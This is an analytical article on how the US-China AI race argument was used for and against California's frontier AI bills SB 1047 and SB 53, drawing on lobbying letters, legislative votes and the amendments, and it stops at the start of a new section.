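# The China race argument in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 legislative fights

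## What did the two bills require, and what is the China race argument?

The China race argument is the claim that lawmakers should reject, or adopt, a rule on American AI developers because of its effect on US competition with China. People on both sides used it in the fights over two California bills on the most powerful AI models, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Both houses of the legislature passed the first, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A state bill could start an argument about China in large part because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters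 in California, so a rule for developers there comes close to a rule for the American industry.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, but a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Both bills therefore identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, which developers can measure.

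Both bills set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, at 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. (The Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of SB 1047, also used the abbreviation for operations on whole numbers.) FLOP here refers to a total number of operations, while FLOPS measures operations per second, and press accounts often confuse the two. SB 1047 had a separate rule for operators of very large computing clusters, defined as those that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of that speed and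 take longer.

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, it applied only to models that nobody had yet built. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described these models as costing more than $100 million to train and being substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, and others can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. This matters for any law that holds developers responsible for what happens to their models after release.

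Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. A state rule gives way when it conflicts with a valid federal law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole field. By its own terms, neither California bill applies where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government.

### The bills

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing, as well as versions retrained on a large scale for more than $10 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harm". This chiefly meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure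 or a lightly supervised model doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, write a "safety and security protocol" and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model for critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, court orders and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

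SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework for "catastrophic" risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property because a model assists with weapons, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or escapes control. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, while smaller developers need only publish a short factual report. Developers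 must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and instead requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

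Later sections cover how much the China argument accounts for the difference between the two bills and why Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

### The timeline

The bill-tracking services LegiScan and LegiPlex reproduce the legislative record. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists the dates on which SB 1047 was before each house. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records the Senate's first floor vote on the bill, and its *Roll Call* (2024) records the veto. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) covers SB 53 from start to finish.

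| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 19 and 22 August 2024 | The Assembly makes its last amendments |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes it (48–16 in the usual published count) |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes (30–9 in the usual published count) |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
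| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| 5 September 2025 | The Assembly amends it for the last time |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes it, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

Press counts of the August 2024 votes vary. Some secondary accounts wrongly give the Assembly's vote on SB 53 as 29–8 or the signing date as 25 September. The table follows the record, which is clear on both points.

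After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published a report on frontier AI policy in 2025, before he signed SB 53. The opening findings of SB 53 cite the working group report with approval.

Both bills passed both houses with comfortable majorities, so the China argument did not stop either one in the legislature. Opposition in the Senate grew between the first vote and the last, from one vote to nine on SB 1047 and from none to eight on SB 53, but the texts had changed in the meantime. According to an analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature (2025), the Assembly's amendments of 5 September added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the Senate's unanimous vote in May was on a rather different bill. Roll calls also don't record reasons, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers how many legislators had China in mind.

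### The argument

Neither bill's findings mention China. Both open by stating that California leads the world in AI innovation and research. Opponents raised the fear that the state, or the country, would lose its lead.

A statement counts as a China race argument here only if the speaker gives a rule's effect on competition with China as a reason for or against the rule. Many complaints about the two bills did not meet that definition. For example, the claim that a safety rule will eliminate jobs in San Francisco, burden start-ups, or send companies to Texas is about California's economy. The line can be blurry, since speakers often made both kinds of argument together, but without it almost any objection to regulation would count.

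Spelled out, the argument against a bill has four premises:

1. The race is close enough for small delays to matter.
2. The bill would slow American developers down or drive them away.
3. Chinese developers would escape the burden.
4. The loss to the United States would outweigh the gain in safety.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should reject the bill. Few people who used the argument stated all four claims, and someone who says only that "China won't wait" leaves the listener to supply the rest. Stating them all is useful because they need quite different kinds of support.

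Premise 1 depends on the size of the gap between American and Chinese developers, and it could be false in two ways. If American developers are years ahead, a delay of some weeks matters little. If China is going to overtake them anyway, because of cheaper electricity or a larger supply of engineers, for example, a state reporting rule will not change the outcome. The premise also depends on what the race is for. "Leading" might mean having the most capable model, the models that most of the world's programmers build on, the strongest military applications, or the companies on one's own soil. A country could lead in one sense but not another, for example by having the most capable model while most programmers build on models from elsewhere.

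For premise 2, delay matters more than expense. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run will not lose a race because it has to pay a compliance team, but it might lose one if it has to hold back a release. SB 1047 could in principle have caused such a delay, since it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 has no waiting period and lets a developer publish its report on the same day as the model, so a defender of premise 2 has to find another source of delay, perhaps the time senior staff spend on compliance or caution about what a published framework commits the company to.

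Premise 3 depends on the limits of enforcement, because neither bill exempts foreign companies. Both define a developer by what it has trained, regardless of where it is, so a company in Shanghai that trained a large enough model would fit the definition as well as one in San Francisco. But the Attorney General can hardly collect a penalty from a firm with no assets or staff within reach of an American court. The premise also requires that Chinese developers face a lighter burden overall. If their own government makes comparable demands, they gain nothing by escaping California's.

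Most of the disagreement ought to be about premise 4, which compares the bill's risks with its benefits. Let *d* be the amount by which the bill raises the chance that China takes the lead, and *L* how bad that would be. Let *r* be the amount by which the bill lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *C* how bad the catastrophe would be. Premise 4 is the claim that *d* × *L* is greater than *r* × *C*. Premises 1 to 3 bear only on *d*, so a person could accept all three and still support the bill if she thought it made a catastrophe appreciably less likely. Someone else could think *d* is tiny and still oppose the bill because he thinks a Chinese lead in AI would itself be a catastrophe.

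### The forms it took

The argument came in several versions in the two fights, and they rely on different premises. The quotations below are invented examples of these versions, and real quotations come later.

The simplest version of the argument is that developers will leave. An invented example is "Pass this bill and the best labs will be gone in a year, and Beijing will be delighted." This is the strong form of premise 2, and it has a gap, because a laboratory that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American. The argument shows a gain for China only if it also assumes that companies would leave the country, that the upheaval would delay them by months, or that some would never start. It is also unclear what companies would achieve by moving within the United States, since neither bill's definition of a developer depends on an address.

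A more specific worry was that China would take the lead in open-weight models. An invented example of the argument is "If American companies stop releasing their weights, the world will build on Chinese ones." SB 1047, at least, gave companies a clear reason to stop. It limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but its duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and many versions that other people had retrained. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor how people use the model or cut them off, as it could if the model stayed on its own servers, so it might decide that not publishing is safest. This version of the argument is about adoption, so it could be sound even if American companies had the most capable models but kept them closed.

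Others stressed that Chinese firms will ignore state law. "Nobody in Hangzhou is going to post a safety plan because Sacramento says so" (invented). This is premise 3, and by itself it does not show that the bill does any harm, since a rule that binds only some of the people who create a risk may still be worth having. But if the dangerous model is going to come from a developer outside the law's reach, then *r*, the amount by which the law reduces risk, is smaller than its supporters suppose. This is probably the bigger problem for defenders of the bills, because it applies even if the compliance burden is light.

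A different kind of objection is that competition with China is a matter of national security, which only the federal government should regulate. This objection concerns who should make the rules, so a person can hold it while wanting stricter rules than California's. People who raise it often also complain that fifty states will write fifty different laws, which would make the burden in premise 2 much heavier than any single bill does. The objection is weak while Congress passes nothing, because leaving the matter to Washington then means having no binding rule. Wiener's office cited congressional paralysis as one reason for acting at state level. The pre-emption clauses in both bills are a partial concession to the objection, since they let California's law give way wherever federal law displaces it.

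Finally, some people reverse the argument and say that safety and security rules protect the American lead. They agree that the race matters, and may well agree that it is close, but they dispute premise 2. They argue that a rival can catch up fastest by stealing a finished model, so a rule that makes theft harder preserves the lead. A former Pentagon official made the point about theft by adversaries in Wiener's release announcing SB 1047. Both bills contain provisions that fit this argument. SB 1047 required protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers like those governments employ, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models. A second argument in Wiener's release is that people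 adopt a technology more widely when they trust it, so safety rules help American products spread.

The reverse form has gaps too. It supports the security provisions far better than the rest, since a company could guard its weights perfectly and publish nothing about its risk assessments. It also assumes that the law would make companies do more than they already do in their own interest, but a developer whose main asset is a file of weights already has strong reasons to protect it. Whether those reasons are strong enough depends partly on who bears the loss. If a rival government steals a model, the company loses its investment, but much of the damage falls on people outside the company.

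## How did opponents use China against SB 1047?

In their first letters against SB 1047, industry groups referred to foreign rivals without naming any. In May 2024, SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, and other business groups wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee. They argued that the bill would hold back the companies whose AI might protect Californians from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond California's control".

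This argument is more about defence than about who wins a race. The assumption is that someone beyond the law's reach will build a dangerous model anyway, and the worry is who will then be able to resist it. If that assumption is right, the bill might even add to the risk, depending on how much it slows defensive work.

In June the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a research group, published a coalition letter warning that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI". NVCA (2024), the association of American venture capital investors, repeated that sentence word for word in its 6 August letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Opponents were evidently sharing text, which is ordinary in lobbying, but it means the number of letters is a poor guide to how many people had thought the argument through.

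Anjney Midha, a partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), used stronger language in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an edited interview that the firm published on 19 June. He said that America and its allies faced "a pretty stiff battle from adversarial countries around the world". Those countries were not slowing down, he said, so the bill was "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves". Midha was answering a question about the biggest threats from language models, and his point was largely the defensive worry again. He argued that the government should equip its defence and law-enforcement agencies with AI, and that slower innovation would leave them without it.

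He came closer to a race argument when he called for open-source collaboration with allies to stop the country from "falling behind our adversarial countries". He also predicted that liability for other people's misuse of a model would drive development "underground or offshore", and that the United States would lose out. But earlier in the interview he had said that start-ups would move to friendlier "states or countries", and the United States loses nothing when a start-up moves to another state. He gave no figures and named no developer that was considering leaving the country.

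Andreessen Horowitz claimed on its campaign site, stopsb1047.com, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The site also gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. The claim is effective as a slogan, but it leaves out which lead was at stake and how a state law would transfer it to China.

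### The Andreessen Horowitz letter of 2 August

On 1 July, Senator Wiener, the bill's author, wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and to Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, to dispute what they were saying about SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a fourteen-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter mentions China in two places.

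Ramaswamy wrote that Chinese companies in particular "are rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models". He argued that this was "the worst time" to burden the field, given how much AI matters to U.S. growth and security. His only source was a *New York Times* article by Meaghan Tobin and Cade Metz, "China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States", published eight days earlier.

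A newspaper article is a reasonable source for the claim that the race is close, but Ramaswamy had just told Wiener that the firm's investments in nearly 100 AI developers gave it "keen insight" into the technology, so one might have expected the firm to offer its own evidence on how Chinese models compared. The larger problem is that a close race is a reason to reject the bill only if the bill would slow American developers enough to matter in such a race. Ramaswamy gave figures for how many models had crossed one of the bill's thresholds and how fast training computation was growing, but he did not estimate how long the bill would delay anyone.

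He raised China again in his section on California's economy, where he warned of losing developers to "other states and countries—including China". He added that the federal government already regarded China as a "country of concern", and cited two executive orders in support. The February 2024 order restricts such countries' access to Americans' personal data, and the January 2021 order deals with apps that Chinese companies control. These orders show that two administrations saw China as a security threat. They are not evidence that an American AI developer would move to China, and if anything they suggest reasons it would not.

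Ramaswamy pointed to Europe to support his fear. He wrote that Apple and Meta had both announced that they would not make AI models available on their devices and platforms in the European Union because of its regulations, and that SB 1047 resembled the EU's AI Act in significant ways. The articles he cited support this less well than he implied. The one on Apple, from *The Verge*, is headlined "Apple may delay AI features in the EU because of its big tech law", and that law is the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that has little in common with SB 1047. Both companies were withholding products from European customers, which supports Ramaswamy's worry that developers might leave California out of their plans but does not show developers moving abroad, let alone to China.

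The letter's arguments are also in tension with each other. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was located, but Ramaswamy thought developers could still avoid the bill's burdens "by moving out of state", because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. If he was right, the argument that companies would leave California became stronger and the argument that China would benefit became weaker, because a company could escape the law by moving to another state. His own examples involved such states: Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, and Apple was building a campus in North Carolina.

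Ramaswamy ended with open-source models, which he argued widen competition and let outsiders inspect them. (Opponents usually said "open source" where this account says "open-weight".) He said the bill offered these models no protection except tax credits that the legislature would have to enact separately, and that it created an advisory committee whose guidelines could only add to their burdens. Curiously, he did not mention China here. A Californian law might help Chinese developers in several ways, and the easiest to describe was that American companies would stop releasing their weights. Other opponents made that argument over the next two weeks.

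### Open-weight models and the academics

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In her letter to Wiener of 7 August, Lofgren (2024) argued that the bill would naturally lead developers to stop releasing open models, because it would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused the technology. She thought smaller companies would then lose access to advanced AI, because they have it only when bigger ones make it available. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer could switch it off at any time.

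Lofgren concluded that the bill could have "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California". She did not say who the United States was competing with. Her evidence was better than most. She cited a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. That report bears on whether open models are dangerous enough to justify the bill. She supported the claim that companies might leave or withhold their products with Meta's decision not to release a model in Europe, citing the same article in *The Verge* that Ramaswamy had used.

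Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. CalMatters, a newsroom that covers California politics, reported his prediction on 14 August 2024. Three of the six best open-source models already came from China, according to Chatbot Arena, a ranking Stoica had helped devise, in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

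This was the most precise version of the China argument made against SB 1047 in 2024. Stoica said which lead he meant, who would take it and by when, and his figure was relevant. But the figure shows that Chinese developers of open models were already level with American ones in August 2024, when no such law was in force anywhere in the United States. It doesn't show how much difference the bill would make. For that, Stoica needed a claim about what American companies would do, especially Meta, whose open model Llama had passed 300 million downloads. Meta had told Wiener in a June letter that the bill would discourage the release of models like Llama. Meta had reason to say this because it had an interest in defeating the bill, but it would also be the one deciding whether to release its models. Stoica's prediction was conditional on the bill becoming law, so the veto left it untested.

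Other academics objected to the effect on open models for different reasons. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wrote an opinion piece against the bill. California's chamber of commerce quoted it at length on 9 August (CalChamber, 2024), including her claim that the restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Li argued that students learn by studying open-weight models, and that a shutdown requirement would further discourage them when they already have far less data and computing power than the big companies. The quoted passages discuss students and universities rather than China, though her point could be extended to China, since a country that trains fewer researchers may fall behind.

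### Why members of Congress and OpenAI brought up China

On 15 August, before the Assembly had voted on the bill, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, urged Governor Newsom to veto it if it reached him. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a republished newspaper report, called the step "admittedly unusual". Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then issued a statement. In the passages that appear in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and said she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property.

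Four days after the joint letter, two of its signatories, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (who represented Palo Alto), went further in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that all the evidence suggested "the United States currently leads China in AI development", but that this lead was "by no means guaranteed", so great care was necessary to avoid damaging American innovation. None of the letter's eight footnotes, which cover subjects from emergent abilities in language models to sextortion, is about China.

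Lofgren and Eshoo thus started from the premise that the United States was ahead, whereas Ramaswamy had started from the premise that China was advancing. Both can be true, since a country can lead while losing ground. But the argument depends on the size of the lead, which Lofgren and Eshoo didn't specify. Lofgren hadn't mentioned China when she wrote to Wiener on her own twelve days earlier.

The remark's position suggests that it was meant to show why California should defer to Congress in this case. It comes in the last paragraph before the contact details, after a passage on when states should defer to Congress and before the point that only the federal government can negotiate international rules on AI. Lofgren and Eshoo had often defended California's laws against federal pre-emption, as they reminded Rivas, so they had to explain why this case was different. Citing China helped them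 do so, because competition with a foreign power is plainly a national matter.

OpenAI used China for the same purpose. In a 21 August letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, OpenAI (2024) mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because AI is important for competitiveness and national security. It mentioned China once, writing that a clear federal framework "would help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China".

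Taken literally, this is a China argument in favour of regulation. Kwon claimed that federal rules would help the United States stay ahead, but not that SB 1047 would put China in front. The closest he came was to say that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". He also gave a more practical reason for keeping states out, which doesn't depend on China. Expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is scarce, he argued, and states that competed for it would dilute what the federal agencies have.

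No federal framework existed, which weakened Kwon's argument. He listed President Biden's executive order on AI, AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one bill would have backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third was about education; none would have given developers a duty to prevent catastrophic harm. In August 2024, the legislature was therefore choosing between SB 1047 and a federal law that Congress might write later, and Kwon did not explain how waiting for that law would help against China.

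### The last weeks before the veto

Most of the business groups that wrote to Newsom argued in general terms. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) to veto the bill if it passed. It feared that SB 1047 would "stifle positive U.S. advancements", duplicate federal work and discourage small businesses from using open-source models. The Chamber cited figures on the value of generative AI and its use by small businesses in California, but did not mention China. On 30 August, after the final votes, two trade associations, SIIA and CTA, warned in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security".

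A coalition of business groups came closer to naming China. In a September veto request, CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, and its partners wrote that SB 1047 "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI", and that those countries might not follow the rules the bill would impose on Californians. The coalition had used the same wording in CCIA (2024), a letter to members of the Assembly on 23 August. It is hard to think of a country other than China that fits this description, so the coalition was in effect making the China argument. It explained more of that argument than the slogan on stopsb1047.com did, by claiming that the bill would weaken an American advantage and that competitors would escape the burden. The coalition also repeated the worry from May about dangerous models "developed elsewhere".

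In September 2024 Stoica was the first signatory of an *Open Letter* asking for a veto. Yann LeCun of New York University, one of the best-known researchers in the field, also signed. The list has 228 entries, though at least four people appear on it twice. The short letter warns that the bill would stifle open-source development, investment and small businesses in California. It does not mention China, although Stoica had made the most specific prediction about China of anyone in the debate.

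Many signatories added their own messages, and two mentioned China. Rahul Sood, the president of the start-up Irreverent Labs, asked, "Who would you rather win, China or America?" Gary Bradski of the Open Source Vision Foundation wrote that it was too early to regulate "while China wants to eat our lunch". About seventy others wrote messages that didn't mention China, and more than a dozen of those were about open-source or open-weight models.

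A message from Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the AI company Nous Research, is stronger evidence than either of these. He said his company had already begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of SB 1047. He compared the bill to the American restrictions on cryptography in the 1990s and remarked that it is "MUCH easier to relocate to another state than another country". He was describing an actual plan to leave and had no reason to play down the danger, yet he was explaining why companies would stay in the United States.

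In order of date, the main statements were these:

| Date (2024) | Document | Does it name China? | Form of the argument | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Coalition letter, SIIA | "Territories beyond California's control" | Dangerous models will come from outside the law's reach | None alongside the claim |
| 19 June | Interview with Midha | No; "adversarial countries" | Rivals will not slow down, and developers will go offshore | None |
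| By July | stopsb1047.com, as quoted by Transformer | Yes | China will take the lead | None quoted |
| By July | Y Combinator founders' letter, as quoted by CalMatters | Not in the quoted passages | Harm to California's technology industry | None quoted |
| 2 August | Letter from Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, in two places | China is catching up, and developers will leave | One newspaper article, two executive orders, Apple and Meta in the EU |
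| 7 August | Letter from Lofgren | No | Fewer open models will hurt US competitiveness, and companies will leave | A federal report on open weights, Meta in the EU |
| 9 August | Fei-Fei Li, as quoted by CalChamber | Not in the quoted passages | Harm to open models and academic research | None quoted |
| 14 August | Ion Stoica, as reported by CalMatters | Yes | Chinese open models will overtake American ones within a year | Chatbot Arena ranking |
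| 15 August | Eight members of Congress, as summarised by Lofgren and Eshoo | Not in the summary | Developers will close their models, and federal controls on weapons materials would work better | None in the summary |
| By 19 August | Pelosi's statement, as quoted by Silicon Republic | Not in the quoted passages | California should lead in AI | None quoted |
| 19 August | Letter from Lofgren and Eshoo | Yes, once | The US lead over China is not secure, and AI is a federal matter | None |
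| 21 August | Letter from OpenAI | Yes, once | Federal rules would help the US stay ahead of China | An opinion piece by OpenAI's chief executive |
| 22 August | Letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No | The bill will stifle US progress and duplicate federal work | None on foreign competition |
| September | Coalition letter, CCIA | "Other countries" | Rivals who ignore the rules will dominate | None alongside the claim |
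| September | *Open Letter* | Not in the letter; two signatories do | Harm to open source, investment and small business in California | None |

In August, opponents largely agreed about American leadership but gave legislators few facts about China. The evidence in the last column consists of one article on Chinese progress, one ranking of open models, and two companies' decisions about their European products. Opponents also cited one another. Kwon cited Lofgren's letter and the warnings from Pelosi and the other members of Congress. The Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight, and a 29 August statement from CCIA (2024) cited Pelosi and all eight. Transformer noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI.

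### How prominent was China beside the other objections?

China was a minor theme. Ramaswamy organised his letter under seven headings: thresholds that might cover start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the "kill switch", and open-source models. He also argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. None of the headings is about China, and the seven objections would be just as strong without the letter's two passages about it.

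Start-ups and liability took up far more of the public argument than China did. Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 130 founders, according to CalMatters, or over 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Reporters picked out its warnings that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", that vague language might "kill California tech", and that the bill could damage the state's technology economy. Wiener called the claim about jail "categorically false". Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, which at least implies competition with other places. Meta argued on the grounds of innovation and open source.

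The audience probably explains much of this. State legislators answer to Californian voters for jobs in the state, so a lobbyist who wants their votes will talk about those jobs before China. A campaign site could use China to give the general public an adversary in a debate about a technical bill. China also helped Lofgren, Eshoo and Kwon argue that California should leave the decision to the federal government. The two letters that discuss federal responsibility most both name China, which fits this explanation, but with so few letters the pattern could be accidental.

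Counting mentions is also a limited measure of influence. An argument can be brief because everyone already accepts it, and many readers in 2024 would have taken "America's global leadership in AI" as a reference to China. These letters don't show whether the China argument influenced Newsom.

### Which objections did the August amendments overtake?

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with substantial amendments, which entered the text four days later. The amendments addressed several of the opponents' loudest complaints. The committee removed the requirement that developers certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, which had prompted the talk of jail. It also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a state agency the bill would have created. Ramaswamy had complained that the division could change the bill's thresholds almost at will, and the coalition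 letter from June had objected to the fees that would fund it. The amended bill still set up a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, as OpenAI pointed out in its letter.

The amendments also changed the rules for people who modify other companies' models. On 2 August, before the amendments, Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. Under the amended bill, a company that retrained someone else's model took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the retraining, so the bill no longer covered most start-ups that build on open models. The final text also limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's own control. This answered the objection that developers would have to be able to shut down copies they had already given away. *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi's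 reply to the members of Congress on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out both limits.

The amendments had mixed results on vagueness. Ramaswamy had attacked the phrase "reasonable assurance", which described how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied in negligence cases for generations. Some opponents were no happier with it. In his message to Newsom, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, argued that companies would have to guess what courts would accept as reasonable, and that the safest choice would be to copy everybody else, which would freeze AI safety practices in their current state.

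The amendments did not resolve the central objection about open models, because the duty of reasonable care still covered unmodified copies and cheaply retrained versions. Lofgren and Eshoo, who wrote after the amendments and praised several of them, still thought the bill would push developers towards closed models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that the changes were made in good faith but said they could not fix the bill's basic fault, which was that it regulated the development of models at all. No amendment could satisfy opponents who thought that only the federal government should act.

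The China argument also survived the amendments, although they should have weakened it. Its force depends on how much the bill would slow American developers, and a bill with no perjury clause, no Frontier Model Division and a lighter rule on retraining would presumably slow them less. Yet Lofgren and Eshoo, Kwon, and the business coalition all made versions of the argument after 15 August, and none of them said how much delay the amended bill would still cause. Opponents who objected to a particular clause had to reconsider once it was removed, but Wiener could not change the progress of Chinese laboratories by amending the bill.

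## How did SB 1047's supporters answer, and what was their own national security case?

Senator Wiener replied at length to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, to Lofgren, and to OpenAI, without mentioning China in any of the replies. The omission is most surprising in the first, where he complained about a website, presumably stopsb1047.com, on which Andreessen Horowitz warned that China would take the lead. He argued instead about what would have to happen before China gained, mainly whether developers would leave and how heavily the bill would burden them.

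### Could a developer escape by leaving California?

Y Combinator had told legislators that companies outside California would escape the bill's burden. In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener called this false. He wrote that the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California", wherever it was based, just as the state's data privacy law does. To avoid the bill, a laboratory would have to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. He made the same point to Lofgren in August and then to OpenAI, when he called the prediction that companies would leave the state a "tired argument".

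Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no "nexus" with California. The bill did not require a developer to do business in the state or deal with Californians before the duties applied.

Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording. Even the enrolled text of SB 1047 has no clause limiting it to companies that do business in California. The privacy law that Wiener compared it to has such a clause, and it is odd that he never added one to SB 1047, given how much he relied on the point.

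Still, moving to Texas might not have freed a company from SB 1047. To show that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders, Andreessen Horowitz quoted *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. But that decision let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even if the farm was in another state. A state can therefore set conditions on what outsiders sell to its residents, and a court might have read SB 1047 that way, at least for the duties that applied when a company released a model to Californians. The duties that applied before training would have been harder to impose on a company that trained its models in Texas. Only a lawsuit could have settled the question, and there was none because the governor vetoed the bill.

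Wiener's reading is a good answer to people worried about California's economy, but it is less help against the China race argument. If developers can't escape the bill by moving, it binds the whole American industry, and a rule that slows every American laboratory matters more in an international race than one that drives some of them to other states. His reading would also cover a Chinese company with Californian customers, though, which partly answers the claim that foreign rivals would escape. Wiener told Lofgren that the approach avoided putting Californian companies at an unfair disadvantage, but he didn't extend this argument to foreign companies. It would have applied to only some of them, because a Chinese developer that served only its home market, or that just put its weights online, might do no business in California.

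Wiener also said that the technology industry had predicted the privacy law would drive companies away, and it had not. Andreessen Horowitz countered with industry figures that ranked California ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and showed that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022. Neither side's evidence is strong. The effects of a law on handling customers' data are a poor guide to the effects of one that could hold back the release of an AI model, and technology companies were cutting staff in many places in those years.

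### Did the bill only ask for what companies had promised?

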